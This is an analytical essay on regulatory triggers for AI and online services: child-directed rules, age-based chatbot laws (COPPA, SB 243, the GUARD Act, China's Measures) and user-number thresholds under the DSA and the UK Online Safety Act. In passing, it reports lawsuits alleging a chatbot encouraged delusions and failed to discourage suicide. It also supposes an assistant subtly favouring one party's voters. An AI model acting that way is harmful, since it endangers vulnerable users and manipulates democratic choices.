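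As in the magnet case, a company's age limit applied to the people it regarded as its users, and a three-year-old who talks to a toy bear has no account with the model's developer. But magnets reached children by accident, whereas a toymaker deliberately puts the model in a product for them, so the developer can find out whether children will use it by asking its business customers.

### What the children's tier does for a talking bear

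Most AI toys are easy to classify in the United States. A toy rocket for ages 3 to 12 is clearly a children's product. Common Sense Media also found cuddly toys labelled 13+ whose advertisements showed children aged 3 to 8. Those are probably children's products too, because the label is hardly a reasonable statement of who will use them.

The classification doesn't help much, though, because the duties were written for physical hazards. A laboratory tests the Kumma bear for hazards such as lead but doesn't test what it says, so the bear could pass every test and still tell a child where the knives are.

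US politicians have looked to other laws. In a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators urged the Federal Trade Commission to act against toymakers that make deceptive claims about educational benefits or break the federal law on children's online privacy. Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy* goes further, offering state legislators a model bill that would ban all AI toys.

The EU adopted a new toy regulation in November 2025. From August 2030, it will require makers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health where relevant.

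### Limits on foreseeable use

The obvious objection to a trigger based on the group a product reaches is that nearly every product reaches children. If foreseeable use by a child were enough, knives, bleach and laptops would all have to meet the rules for children's products.

Regulators have several ways to limit which products must be made safe for children. The US definition of a children's product covers only products mainly for children, and it ignores misuse. The AI Act similarly leaves foreseeable misuse out of the test for its high-risk tier. The EU's general safety rule does take children's likely behaviour into account, but it accepts the minimum risks compatible with a product's use. For example, a kitchen knife has to be sharp, so its maker doesn't have to make it safe for a toddler.

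The 2022 magnet rule is narrower. It prohibits only magnets that are both small and strong, and only in the kinds of products that appeal to children. CPSC left out home and kitchen magnets, such as those in shower curtains, because children find them less attractive and adults are less likely to give them to children. The hobby groups called this arbitrary, and CPSC's sample gives them some support, with 51 cases from home and kitchen products and 54 from jewellery. But far more homes presumably have kitchen magnets than magnetic earrings, so the risk from each kitchen magnet may be much lower. The Tenth Circuit accepted CPSC's reasoning.

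CPSC must also show that a safety rule addresses an unreasonable risk, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would be enough. The 2016 decision shows that a court may take these conditions seriously even when the victims are children.

Some of these limits would work for AI products. An official can tell that a talking teddy bear appeals to children and that an assistant for accountants doesn't. A general assistant is harder to classify because it looks like a tool for adults, but children can use it for homework or companionship.

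The limit on hazard is the hardest to copy. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a magnet's flux index and get about the same result each time, and a maker whose magnets score 314 knows how far the score must fall. No comparable number exists for a conversation. Common Sense Media's 27% depends on what its researchers asked, and new questions or a model update could change it. Without such a measure, a rule that covered every AI product children might foreseeably use could not exempt the harmless ones.

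## Chatbot and online-safety rules triggered by children and other vulnerable people

Unlike the maker of a physical product, an online service can ask its users how old they are. Laws that protect children online differ mainly in how much they require a service to find out about users' ages. Some apply if a service is directed to children, some if its operator actually knows that a user is a child, and some if children are likely to use it.

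### Services directed to children

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 US law, protects children under 13. The operator of a covered service must tell parents what it collects and get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law.

COPPA covers commercial services directed at children. The FTC weighs factors listed in eCFR's *§ 312.2 Definitions*, including cartoon characters, music, child celebrities, language, advertising and reliable evidence about who actually uses the service. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a service can be child-directed even if its terms ban children, so the company's own statement doesn't settle the matter. But a service isn't child-directed "just because some children visit", according to FTC guidance quoted in Inside Privacy's *Federal Trade Commission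 Updates, Streamlines COPPA FAQs*.

A cartoon puzzle site might appeal to children even if they aren't its main audience. COPPA's rules let such a "mixed audience" site ask visitors their age, in a neutral way that doesn't encourage lying, and treat only those under 13 as children. A site aimed primarily at children must treat every user as a child.

### Actual knowledge

COPPA also covers services for the general public, but only when the operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. According to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, a guide for businesses, these operators don't have to investigate their users' ages. They gain actual knowledge if, for example, they ask for a date of birth and a ten-year-old enters a real one, or if they ask "What grade are you in?" and the answer suggests the user is under 13.

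COPPA's duties begin when a general service has actual knowledge that a user is a child, which gives companies a reason not to ask users' ages. The FTC's *COPPA* policy statement on age verification removes only part of that reason. The FTC promises not to act against general services that collect personal data to check ages without first getting a parent's consent, provided they use the data for nothing else and delete it promptly. But if the check shows that a user is 11, the service must then comply with COPPA.

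Chatbots complicate the test because children tell them things unprompted. The FTC guide says that "asking for or otherwise collecting" information that establishes a visitor is under 13 brings an operator under COPPA. A child who types that her fourth-grade teacher has set a spelling test has arguably supplied that information. But the operator's employees might never read her message, and the guide's examples for ordinary websites all involve answers to a question the site asked, so it isn't clear that a remark in a chat would count.

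### Services that children are likely to use

The UK's Online Safety Act protects everyone under 18, and a provider can't avoid its duties by claiming not to know that children use its service. *Children's access assessment duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024, last updated June 2026), a guide from the regulator Ofcom, describes a two-stage assessment that every search service and "user-to-user" service, such as a social network, must complete.

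The provider first decides whether children can get into the service. To conclude that they can't, it must use highly effective age checks, such as matching a face to a photo ID, and keep out anyone the checks haven't identified as an adult. Terms that say the service is for over-18s don't count as an age check.

If children can access a service, the provider decides whether a significant number of them use it, or whether it is the kind of service likely to attract a significant number. The Act doesn't define "significant". Ofcom says that even a relatively small number could be significant if the risk of harm is high, and advises providers to err on the side of caution. A provider that concludes children are unlikely to use its service must record its evidence and repeat the assessment within a year.

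Under section 37 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, only part of a service needs to meet these conditions. The provider must then assess the risks to children and take steps to protect them.

### One assistant and three young users

Suppose a general assistant is open to anyone aged 13 or over. It can search the web, and it asks for a date of birth but doesn't check it. Its maker advertises to office workers and university students. The table shows which tests would protect three of its users.

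| User | Directed to children (COPPA) | Actual knowledge (COPPA) | Likely to be accessed by children (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 11, enters her real date of birth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aged 11, claims to be 14 | No | Probably not, unless the company learns her age another way | Yes |
| Aged 16 | No | No, because COPPA stops at 13 | Yes |

The UK result is almost certain for a popular assistant. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in 10 children use chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults.

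But the assessment applies only to services that the Act covers. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that doesn't let users interact with each other, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. The assistant in the example is covered because it searches the web. If its maker removed the search function, the assistant could still talk to a lonely 16-year-old all night, but the Act would no longer protect any of the three users.

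This gap has already affected enforcement. CREATe, a UK research centre on copyright and the creative economy, reports that Ofcom decided in February 2026 not to investigate xAI over its stand-alone Grok app, while it continued to investigate the social network X. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects the government to use powers from two Acts of April 2026 to strengthen Ofcom's authority over chatbots. The gap was still open in early December.

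### California's SB 243

Lawmakers writing rules for chatbots have to decide which chatbots to cover before they can decide which users to protect. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd, *SB 243*), applies to companion chatbots. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) defines these as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

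The word "capable" in SB 243's definition probably brings general assistants under the law. SB 243 exempts bots that serve only certain purposes, such as customer service, technical help or a company's own operations, but people also use general assistants to talk about their lives. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says a chatbot's purpose isn't decisive if no exemption applies. The definition is slightly broader than the one in New York's 2025 law on companion chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243, unlike New York's law, doesn't mention whether a chatbot remembers past conversations or starts new ones unprompted.

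Some of the duties protect all users. An operator must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it isn't one.

Other duties apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. The operator must tell that user that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. The knowledge requirement is close to COPPA's actual-knowledge test, but with an age limit of 18 instead of 13. It has the same weakness, because an operator that never learns its users' ages does not have to send the reminders. The operator must still warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

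Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which may show for the first time how common conversations with users in crisis are.

### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

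The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both the original bill and the committee's substantially amended version. The original would require age verification for every AI chatbot, while the amended version would require it only for AI companions. The amended version would also require all chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and prohibit them from claiming to be licensed professionals.

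A general assistant is clearly a chatbot under the bill, because it takes open-ended questions and isn't limited to a narrow purpose. It may also be a companion, but that is less clear. The original definition covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship or therapy, so much would have depended on the maker's intent. The amended definition is based on behaviour. It covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and, for example, "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". An assistant that responds warmly when a teenager says he has no friends could meet this definition, even if its maker built it for office work.

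If general assistants count as companions, the committee's amendment narrowed the bill much less than it seems. Providers would have to freeze every existing account until its owner proved they were an adult, and typing in a birth date wouldn't be enough. A provider could try to stay outside the definition by training its assistant to respond coolly to anything personal, but that might be bad for the people the bill is meant to protect.

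The bill also creates offences that don't depend on the companion definition. A company could be fined up to $250,000 per offence for making a chatbot available if it knows, or recklessly disregards, that the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide.

### China's rules on human-like services

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services have applied since 15 July 2026. They cover services that provide the public with continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, question answering, work assistants and education among the excluded services.

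City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, shows that Article 2 excludes the listed services only if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. A general assistant that only answers questions is therefore excluded, but one with a persona that keeps a user company every evening probably isn't. Adding such a feature to an existing product also requires a safety assessment.

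Under the Measures, providers may not offer virtual relatives or partners to anyone under 18, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and parental controls. They must also give elderly users, a group the Measures don't define by age, prominent warnings and guidance on healthy use. All users get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

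The Measures also base some duties on audience size. A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator when its service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. Launching a service also requires an assessment, so the regulator will usually have seen one already, and the thresholds mainly lead to a second assessment once the service has grown. This second assessment must cover users' ages and how long they spend on the service. A companion chatbot used by a few thousand very lonely people would not reach the thresholds, but its provider would still have to protect any minors among them.

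Fines are small by international standards. They run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health. An order to stop providing the service would be a bigger threat to most companies.

### Exploiting vulnerability under the AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. A system breaks this ban only if it materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

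The ban covers general assistants because it applies to "an AI system", with no exception for general-purpose ones. It doesn't require proof that the provider meant to exploit people, because the Article covers distortion that is either the "objective" or the "effect" of the system. A chatbot might break the ban if it kept a depressed 14-year-old awake night after night by telling her it would be hurt if she left, but giving her bad advice about her homework would not exploit her age.

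The ban doesn't depend on how many children use a product, so a provider can't avoid it by excluding children in its terms. But it is much closer to a standard than to a rule. A provider can tell whether it has checked a user's age, but it may not learn whether it has "materially distorted" somebody's behaviour until an authority examines a case.

### Teenagers who use chatbots for company

In a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 US teenagers, published in 2025, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, such as practising conversation or seeking emotional support. In Britain, Ofcom reported in November 2026 that children and adults use chatbots for companionship.

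These surveys justify some concern about exposure, but they don't show how much harm chatbots do. Lonely teenagers may be more likely to use companion chatbots, so a link between heavy use and unhappiness wouldn't show which caused the other. The adults in Ofcom's research also show that chatbot companionship isn't only a children's issue.

The most serious claims of harm come from lawsuits. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says its protections for different ages lead the industry. Character.AI, a companion service, faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors before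 it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

The suits against OpenAI concern a general assistant, so a law that covered only products sold as companions would not apply to it. The claims are allegations, and a complaint contains only one side's selection from what may be thousands of messages.

### Age checks in practice

Every rule that treats minors differently depends on someone identifying which users are minors. Some of the best evidence on what happens without effective checks comes from Ofcom's *Online Safety Industry Bulletin* (2026), which found that 72% of children aged 8 to 12 were using sites and apps with a minimum age of 13. These children are mostly of ages that COPPA protects, but a service that accepts a child's false birth date has no actual knowledge of the child's age.

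Regulators can get companies to introduce stronger age checks. Pornography services in the UK must use highly effective ones. At the end of January 2026, 77 of the 100 most popular services had age checks, another seven had blocked UK users, and 16 had done neither. Ofcom fined one company £1.35 million and another £800,000 for failing to introduce checks.

These figures measure how many companies have adopted checks, not how many fewer children see pornography. A child can move to one of the remaining 16 services, borrow a parent's identity document, or use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. VPN use in Britain roughly doubled when the checks began in July 2025, then partly fell. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from children and how much from adults who didn't want to identify themselves.

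Age-based rules may be harder to apply to chatbots than to pornography sites. A pornography site only has to keep minors out, while the provider of a general assistant might want to let a 15-year-old use it for algebra but change how it responds when she talks about her feelings. To do that, the provider has to know her age and recognise what kind of conversation she is having.

### What age checks cost everyone else

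A service can't check which users are children without checking the adults too. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the GUARD Act's language overly broad. Britain's plan to put age limits on some social media raises a similar problem, and *Fact sheet* (2026), from DCMS, the government department for culture and media, addresses whether all adults will have to prove their age. The loss of privacy is particularly serious with chatbots, because people tell them about illnesses, debts and affairs that they might not mention under their own names.

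Supporters can answer that the law could limit what companies do with the data. The GUARD Act would require companies to collect only the data they need and to encrypt it, and would forbid them to sell it. The FTC attaches similar conditions to its promise not to enforce COPPA against age checks. These conditions reduce the risk of misuse, but they don't restore anonymity, since the GUARD Act would also require every user of a companion to have an account.

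Many protections don't need an age check. California's suicide protocol applies to all users, and adults lose almost nothing if a chatbot refers them to a crisis line. Only measures that would be unfair to adults, such as a ban on romantic companions, need one. Lawmakers can therefore weaken the case for checking everyone's age by putting more of the protection into duties that benefit all users.

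### Free speech

US courts have blocked some laws of this kind because they restrict speech. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 borrowed the British test, covering online services that children under 18 were likely to access. It required companies to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged the Act. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this central duty probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that the state was making companies decide on its behalf what speech was harmful.

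The 2024 ruling was about the duty, not who was likely to use a service. In 2025 the trial judge blocked the whole law, partly because its coverage depended on a service's content. California appealed that decision.

Age checks can be constitutional. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them for pornography sites. But that law covers material that minors have no constitutional right to see, and minors do have a right to read and discuss most of what a general assistant produces. A narrow duty, such as telling users that a chatbot isn't human, would probably have a better chance in court than a ban on emotional conversations. The GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors would almost certainly be challenged in court.

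### Age as a sign of vulnerability

A 45-year-old man whose wife has just died may be in more danger from a chatbot than a cheerful 17-year-old, but most of these laws give special protection only to the teenager. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises China's Measures for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and proposes that mental state should count as well.

The Measures already do this in part. A provider that finds any user in extreme distress must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help. If it finds clear signs of suicide or self-harm, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. What users say also triggers California's suicide protocol, whatever their age.

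Rules triggered by a user's mental state are hard to apply because providers have to infer that state from private conversations and will often be wrong. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a service's million users are in a crisis in a given week. The provider's software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 900 people who are in a crisis and 9,990 who aren't, so only about one in twelve flagged users needs help. That error rate is tolerable if the provider only shows flagged users a helpline number, but not if it calls their relatives.

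A provider can check a person's age before the first conversation, and age changes predictably, so it is more useful for deciding which version of a product someone gets. Signs of distress are more useful for deciding how the product should respond at that moment, because mental state can change in an evening. Neither is a good substitute for the other, and a law that relied on age alone would miss most adults who become distressed.

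### People who never use the system

Children's access tests count users, and the companion laws protect people who talk to a chatbot, but AI also affects many people when somebody else uses it. Suppose a woman who lives on a disability pension and has a nine-year-old son applies to rent a flat. The landlord uses software that scores applicants on their income, credit history and past disputes with landlords, and it ranks her last. She doesn't know that the software exists.

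She and her son are vulnerable by almost any definition, but none of the laws in this section helps them much:

- COPPA protects personal information that a service collects online from a child. The son has never used the software, and his mother filled in the form.
- The UK assessment counts children who use a service. The only user here is the landlord.
- SB 243, the GUARD Act's companion rules and China's Measures all require some kind of conversation or emotional interaction, and there was none.
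- Article 5(1)(b) comes closest, because it protects any "natural person" and mentions both disability and economic hardship. But the software must distort the behaviour of the vulnerable person, and it changed only what the landlord did.

Rewriting these triggers to count everyone the software scores would not help much either. The provider would then have to find out which applicants were disabled or had children. Landlords are often better off not knowing this, because the information makes it easier to discriminate against the people the triggers are meant to protect.

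A use-case list avoids this problem because it can cover tenant screening whoever the applicants are. Colorado's 2024 act did this by including housing. Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't list housing, but it could still cover the woman's case if the software counts as evaluating her creditworthiness, which is a listed use. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, but only if the decision relied on a high-risk system from the list.

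## The number of users as a trigger

The two leading reach triggers, which depend on how many people use a service, are in two online-safety laws, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 and the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023. The drafters had social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind, but the upper tiers of both laws have also included at least part of ChatGPT since the summer of 2026.

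### The EU threshold

The DSA's top tier covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. An online platform is a service, such as a social network or marketplace, that stores information from its users and spreads it to the public. Each provider publishes its own six-month average, and the European Commission designates services that reach the threshold as "very large". The extra duties start four months later. Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the Commission to end a designation if the service stays below the threshold for a year.

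The General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) lists the duties that come with the tier. The provider of a very large platform must:

- assess the systemic risks its service creates, and change its design, terms or advertising if necessary
- pay for an independent audit
- offer a version of its recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling
- publish a searchable archive of its advertisements
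- give researchers access to some of its data
- set up an internal compliance function, publish transparency reports and pay the Commission a supervisory fee

Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*. The Commission has already fined X €120 million, the marketplace Temu €200 million and the marketplace AliExpress €550 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

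The DSA names four groups of systemic risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The number of users alone determines whether a service is in the tier. Once it is, the provider has to consider how probable and how severe each risk is.

Under the recitals in the DSA's final text (Council of the European Union, 2022), a user is anyone who sees or hears information on the service at least once in the period, with or without an account. Someone who opens an app once a month therefore counts the same as a teenager who spends six hours a day on it. That may not matter much for a marketplace, but for a companion chatbot, hours of use are probably a better sign of risk than the number of users.

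### The UK categories

The Online Safety Act places basic duties, including the children's access assessment, on services of every size. Larger services have further duties if they fall into one of three categories. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, first published in July 2026, sets out the categories and lists the services in each.

| Category | Average monthly UK users | Features also required | Services on the register |
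|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first route | More than 34 million | A system that recommends content | 11 by either route, including TikTok, YouTube and Reddit |
| 1, second route | More than 7 million | A system that recommends content, and a way to forward or share other users' content | (as above) |
| 2A | More than 7 million | A search engine, other than certain specialised ones | 4: Google Search, Bing, ChatGPT Search and a Facebook search assistant |
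| 2B | More than 3 million | Private direct messages between users | 24, including Discord, Airbnb and Pornhub |

Thirty-four million people is about half the UK's population, and seven million is about a tenth, which is similar to the EU's threshold as a share of population.

Unlike the DSA, the UK rules require particular features as well as a minimum number of users, so they take some account of the hazard. A recommender system shows people posts they never looked for, and a share button lets those posts spread further. Private messaging, the feature in Category 2B, distinguishes hazardous services less well. Strangers can misuse private messages to approach children, but messaging is so common that the category also includes Uber Eats, the car marketplace Autotrader and the fitness app Strava.

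Ofcom also keeps a list of services that are close to Category 1. A service joins it at 75% of either user threshold, which means 25.5 million users, or 5.25 million for services with both of the features in the second route. The list currently consists of iMessage, Messenger, Threads and Wikipedia. Being listed brings no extra duties, but it gives Ofcom and the companies some warning.

### How ChatGPT became a search engine

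ChatGPT is an example of a product that the drafters of a user-number trigger didn't foresee. OpenAI publishes EU user numbers for ChatGPT's web search feature, but not for the assistant as a whole.

| Figure for the period to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Reported in April 2026 | 159.1 million |
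| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first two figures. The latest, which OpenAI published in October 2025 on its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is more than twice the threshold.

The DSA's user threshold applies only to online platforms and search engines, and an assistant that writes a private answer to a private question isn't obviously either. GDN Online quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that language models could fall under the DSA but that officials had to decide "case-by-case". The Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. It was still working on the question in late April, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over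 classification under EU digital law*.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts "including by searching the web". The extra duties apply from around the turn of the year, about fourteen months after OpenAI first reported user numbers above the threshold. The delay came from deciding what kind of service ChatGPT was, as nobody seems to have doubted the user numbers.

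It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the 159.1 million people who used search are only some of ChatGPT's EU users, and that the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web. The designation doesn't appear to separate search from chat. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one. The Commission may share that view, but it had not published the decision itself by early November.

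Ofcom's register lists ChatGPT Search in Category 2A. A footnote limits the extra duties to the search engine and the search content it presents. The entry "does not constitute a finding" that these duties apply to the whole chatbot.

Suppose a teenager asks ChatGPT whether she can take a painkiller after drinking. If the assistant searches the web and summarises three health sites, the answer is probably search content, and OpenAI's Category 2A duties cover it. If the model answers from what it learned in training, Ofcom has made no finding that those duties apply. She sees the same window in both cases, and the second answer may well be less reliable because it has no sources she could check.

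A reach trigger therefore works only after a service fits a listed type. Like a use-case list, it depends on categories written in advance, so the DSA shares the Online Safety Act's gap for some stand-alone chatbots, even for a companion chatbot with 100 million users. The same chatbot might be supervised if its owner built it into a platform that the Commission had already designated. X is such a platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation that covers X's chatbot, Grok.

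General-purpose models raise another difficulty, because the DSA counts the users of each service separately. If 500 companies build apps on one model and each app has 200,000 users in the EU, a fault in the model could affect up to 100 million people, but no single app comes near the threshold of 45 million. The EU AI Act partly closes this gap, since the criteria in its Annex XIII for classifying models include the number of registered users.

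### Disputes about counting

Companies and regulators have disagreed about which users to count, even though a user threshold is supposed to be easy to apply. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets other sellers use its website. Only the second activity makes it an online platform. More than 83 million people used the website each month, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them counted, based on the other sellers' share of sales by value.

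The General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), people count as users if they saw information from other sellers, whether or not they bought anything. Zalando couldn't tell who had seen it, so the Commission could count everybody. When Zalando and another company sold the same shoe, for example, shoppers saw one product page and learned who the seller was only after they had chosen a size.

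Zalando appealed in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. The company now reports an average of 74.5 million users for its own retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content, according to the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated in November 2026. The second figure is well below the threshold, but the Commission publishes providers' figures without accepting their methods, and Zalando is still on the list.

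The Commission has never adopted an official method for counting users. The law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) notes that providers use different methods, so their figures aren't comparable. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million visits from people who weren't logged in, while Booking.com reports only that it has more than 45 million users. The General Court didn't think the lack of an official method made the law too uncertain. Providers must choose a reliable method themselves, and it must not underestimate the number of users.

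A company near the threshold has a reason to prefer a low count. When the first figures came out in 2023, Telegram reported just over 38 million EU users, the second-hand marketplace Vinted just over 37 million and Pornhub 33 million. *VLOPs or flops*, by the digital-rights group Access Now, compared these figures with the companies' marketing material and other public data and concluded that several companies had probably deflated theirs. It estimated, for example, that Telegram already had at least 135 million EU users in 2021.

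Access Now was probably right about Pornhub, which the Commission designated in December 2023 after determining for itself that the site had more than 45 million users. The evidence is weaker for the others, and neither Telegram nor Vinted was on the Commission's list in November 2026. A platform can also honestly report a low figure, because private messages don't count as spreading information to the public. WhatsApp entered the top tier in January 2026 because Channels, its broadcasting feature, had 51.7 million users, and people who only sent private messages weren't counted.

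The Zalando ruling gives providers less reason to measure badly, since a provider that can't separate its users may have to count them all. The ruling doesn't help when a provider has a plausible method and only the provider can see the data.

Services can also leave the tier. The Commission designated the pornography site Stripchat in December 2023 and ended the designation in May 2025, after its audience had fallen below 45 million. The top-tier duties lapsed four months later. A smaller audience exposes fewer people, but the drop did not make the site safer for its remaining users.

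### Wikipedia and the late British register

Ofcom planned to publish its register in the summer of 2025 but postponed it because of a lawsuit by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia.

Wikimedia feared that the government's thresholds would put Wikipedia in Category 1 alongside the big social networks. Category 1 services have to let adult users verify their identity and let them filter out people who haven't. This might protect someone on a social network from anonymous abuse. But Wikipedia's volunteers often write under pseudonyms and correct one another's work, and Wikimedia argued that a vandal could verify an account and then stop unverified editors from repairing the damage.

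The High Court dismissed the claim in August 2025. Ofcom had not yet put Wikipedia in any category, and the judge left room for a new challenge if Ofcom imposed duties that seriously hampered the site. Ofcom sent companies its provisional decisions in March 2026 and published the register in July, almost three years after the Act became law. It is still consulting on many of the additional duties, including the one on identity verification.

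Wikipedia is on the 75% list, where Ofcom links it to the 34 million threshold, so it must have at least 25.5 million UK users. That is far more than the 7 million in the second route to Category 1, so Ofcom must have concluded that Wikipedia lacks at least one of the two features that route also requires. Without the feature requirement, Wikipedia's audience might have put it in Category 1. The EU has no such requirement, and the Commission designated Wikipedia in its first round in April 2023. Its current figure is 151.1 million users.

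### Small services with high risks

A threshold based on user numbers can also leave out a dangerous service because few people use it. To prevent this, Parliament changed the Online Safety Bill in 2023 so that ministers could put a service in Category 1 for its features, whatever its size. Ofcom nevertheless recommended a minimum number of users for every category, and the government followed its advice in December 2024. Suicide-prevention charities objected that the regulations left out small forums whose members encourage one another to kill themselves.

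The government could reply that the basic duties already cover such forums, since encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK. Ofcom set up a team for small but risky services, and in April 2025 it opened an investigation into a suicide forum. Category 1 duties also may not have helped much in that case. They include giving adults tools to avoid some legal but harmful content, and people who join a forum for that content are unlikely to switch the tools on. But the charities were right that the number of members a forum has is poor evidence of how dangerous it is.

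Amazon made a related argument in its own case against the DSA, claiming that illegal products are more likely to turn up on small marketplaces because large ones care more about their reputations. The General Court didn't decide whether that was true. It considered it enough that illegal products could also appear on large marketplaces and reach more people there.

The expected number of harms is the number of users multiplied by the rate of harm per user.

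| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 46 million | 200,000 |
| Serious harms per year | 1 per 10 million users | 1 per 10,000 users |
| Expected harms per year | 4.6 | 20 |
| Above the EU threshold? | Yes | No |

Service B does more than four times as much harm as service A with less than half a percent of its users, because each user is a thousand times more likely to be harmed. A threshold of 45 million users puts only A in the higher tier. This result depends on the rates of harm. If A harmed one user in every 2 million, it would cause 23 harms a year, more than B, and the threshold would put the more harmful service in the higher tier.

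Lowering the threshold enough to cover B would be a poor solution. Suppose 1,000 services have 200,000 users each, and all except B are as safe per user as A. Each of the 999 safe services would cause one serious harm every fifty years, so together they would cause about 20 a year, the same as B alone. A threshold of 200,000 users would put all 1,000 services in the higher tier, and every owner would have to pay for an audit. To find B, a regulator needs some evidence of hazard, such as a service's subject, its features or the number of complaints about it.

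### The case for counting users

The sums above count harm as separate injuries. Defenders of reach triggers can answer that very large services also do a kind of harm that these sums leave out. The General Court took this view when Amazon argued that marketplaces can't create "systemic" risks because, unlike banks, they aren't connected in a way that spreads trouble from one to the next. The court replied that the DSA is about risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the population. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, reads the judgment as resting on reach, scale and disproportionate impact on society. He still sees a resemblance to banking law, which also puts stricter preventive duties on institutions large enough to do great damage.

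Elections are the clearest example. Suppose 20,000 votes decide an election, and an assistant that 10 million voters use is slightly more encouraging to one party's supporters when they ask how to vote. It could produce 20,000 extra votes by bringing out one more person in every 500. A forum with 200,000 voters would have to bring out one in ten, which is much harder to do and much easier to notice. The extra votes could change who governs the country, even though no voter has suffered an injury that could be added to the table.

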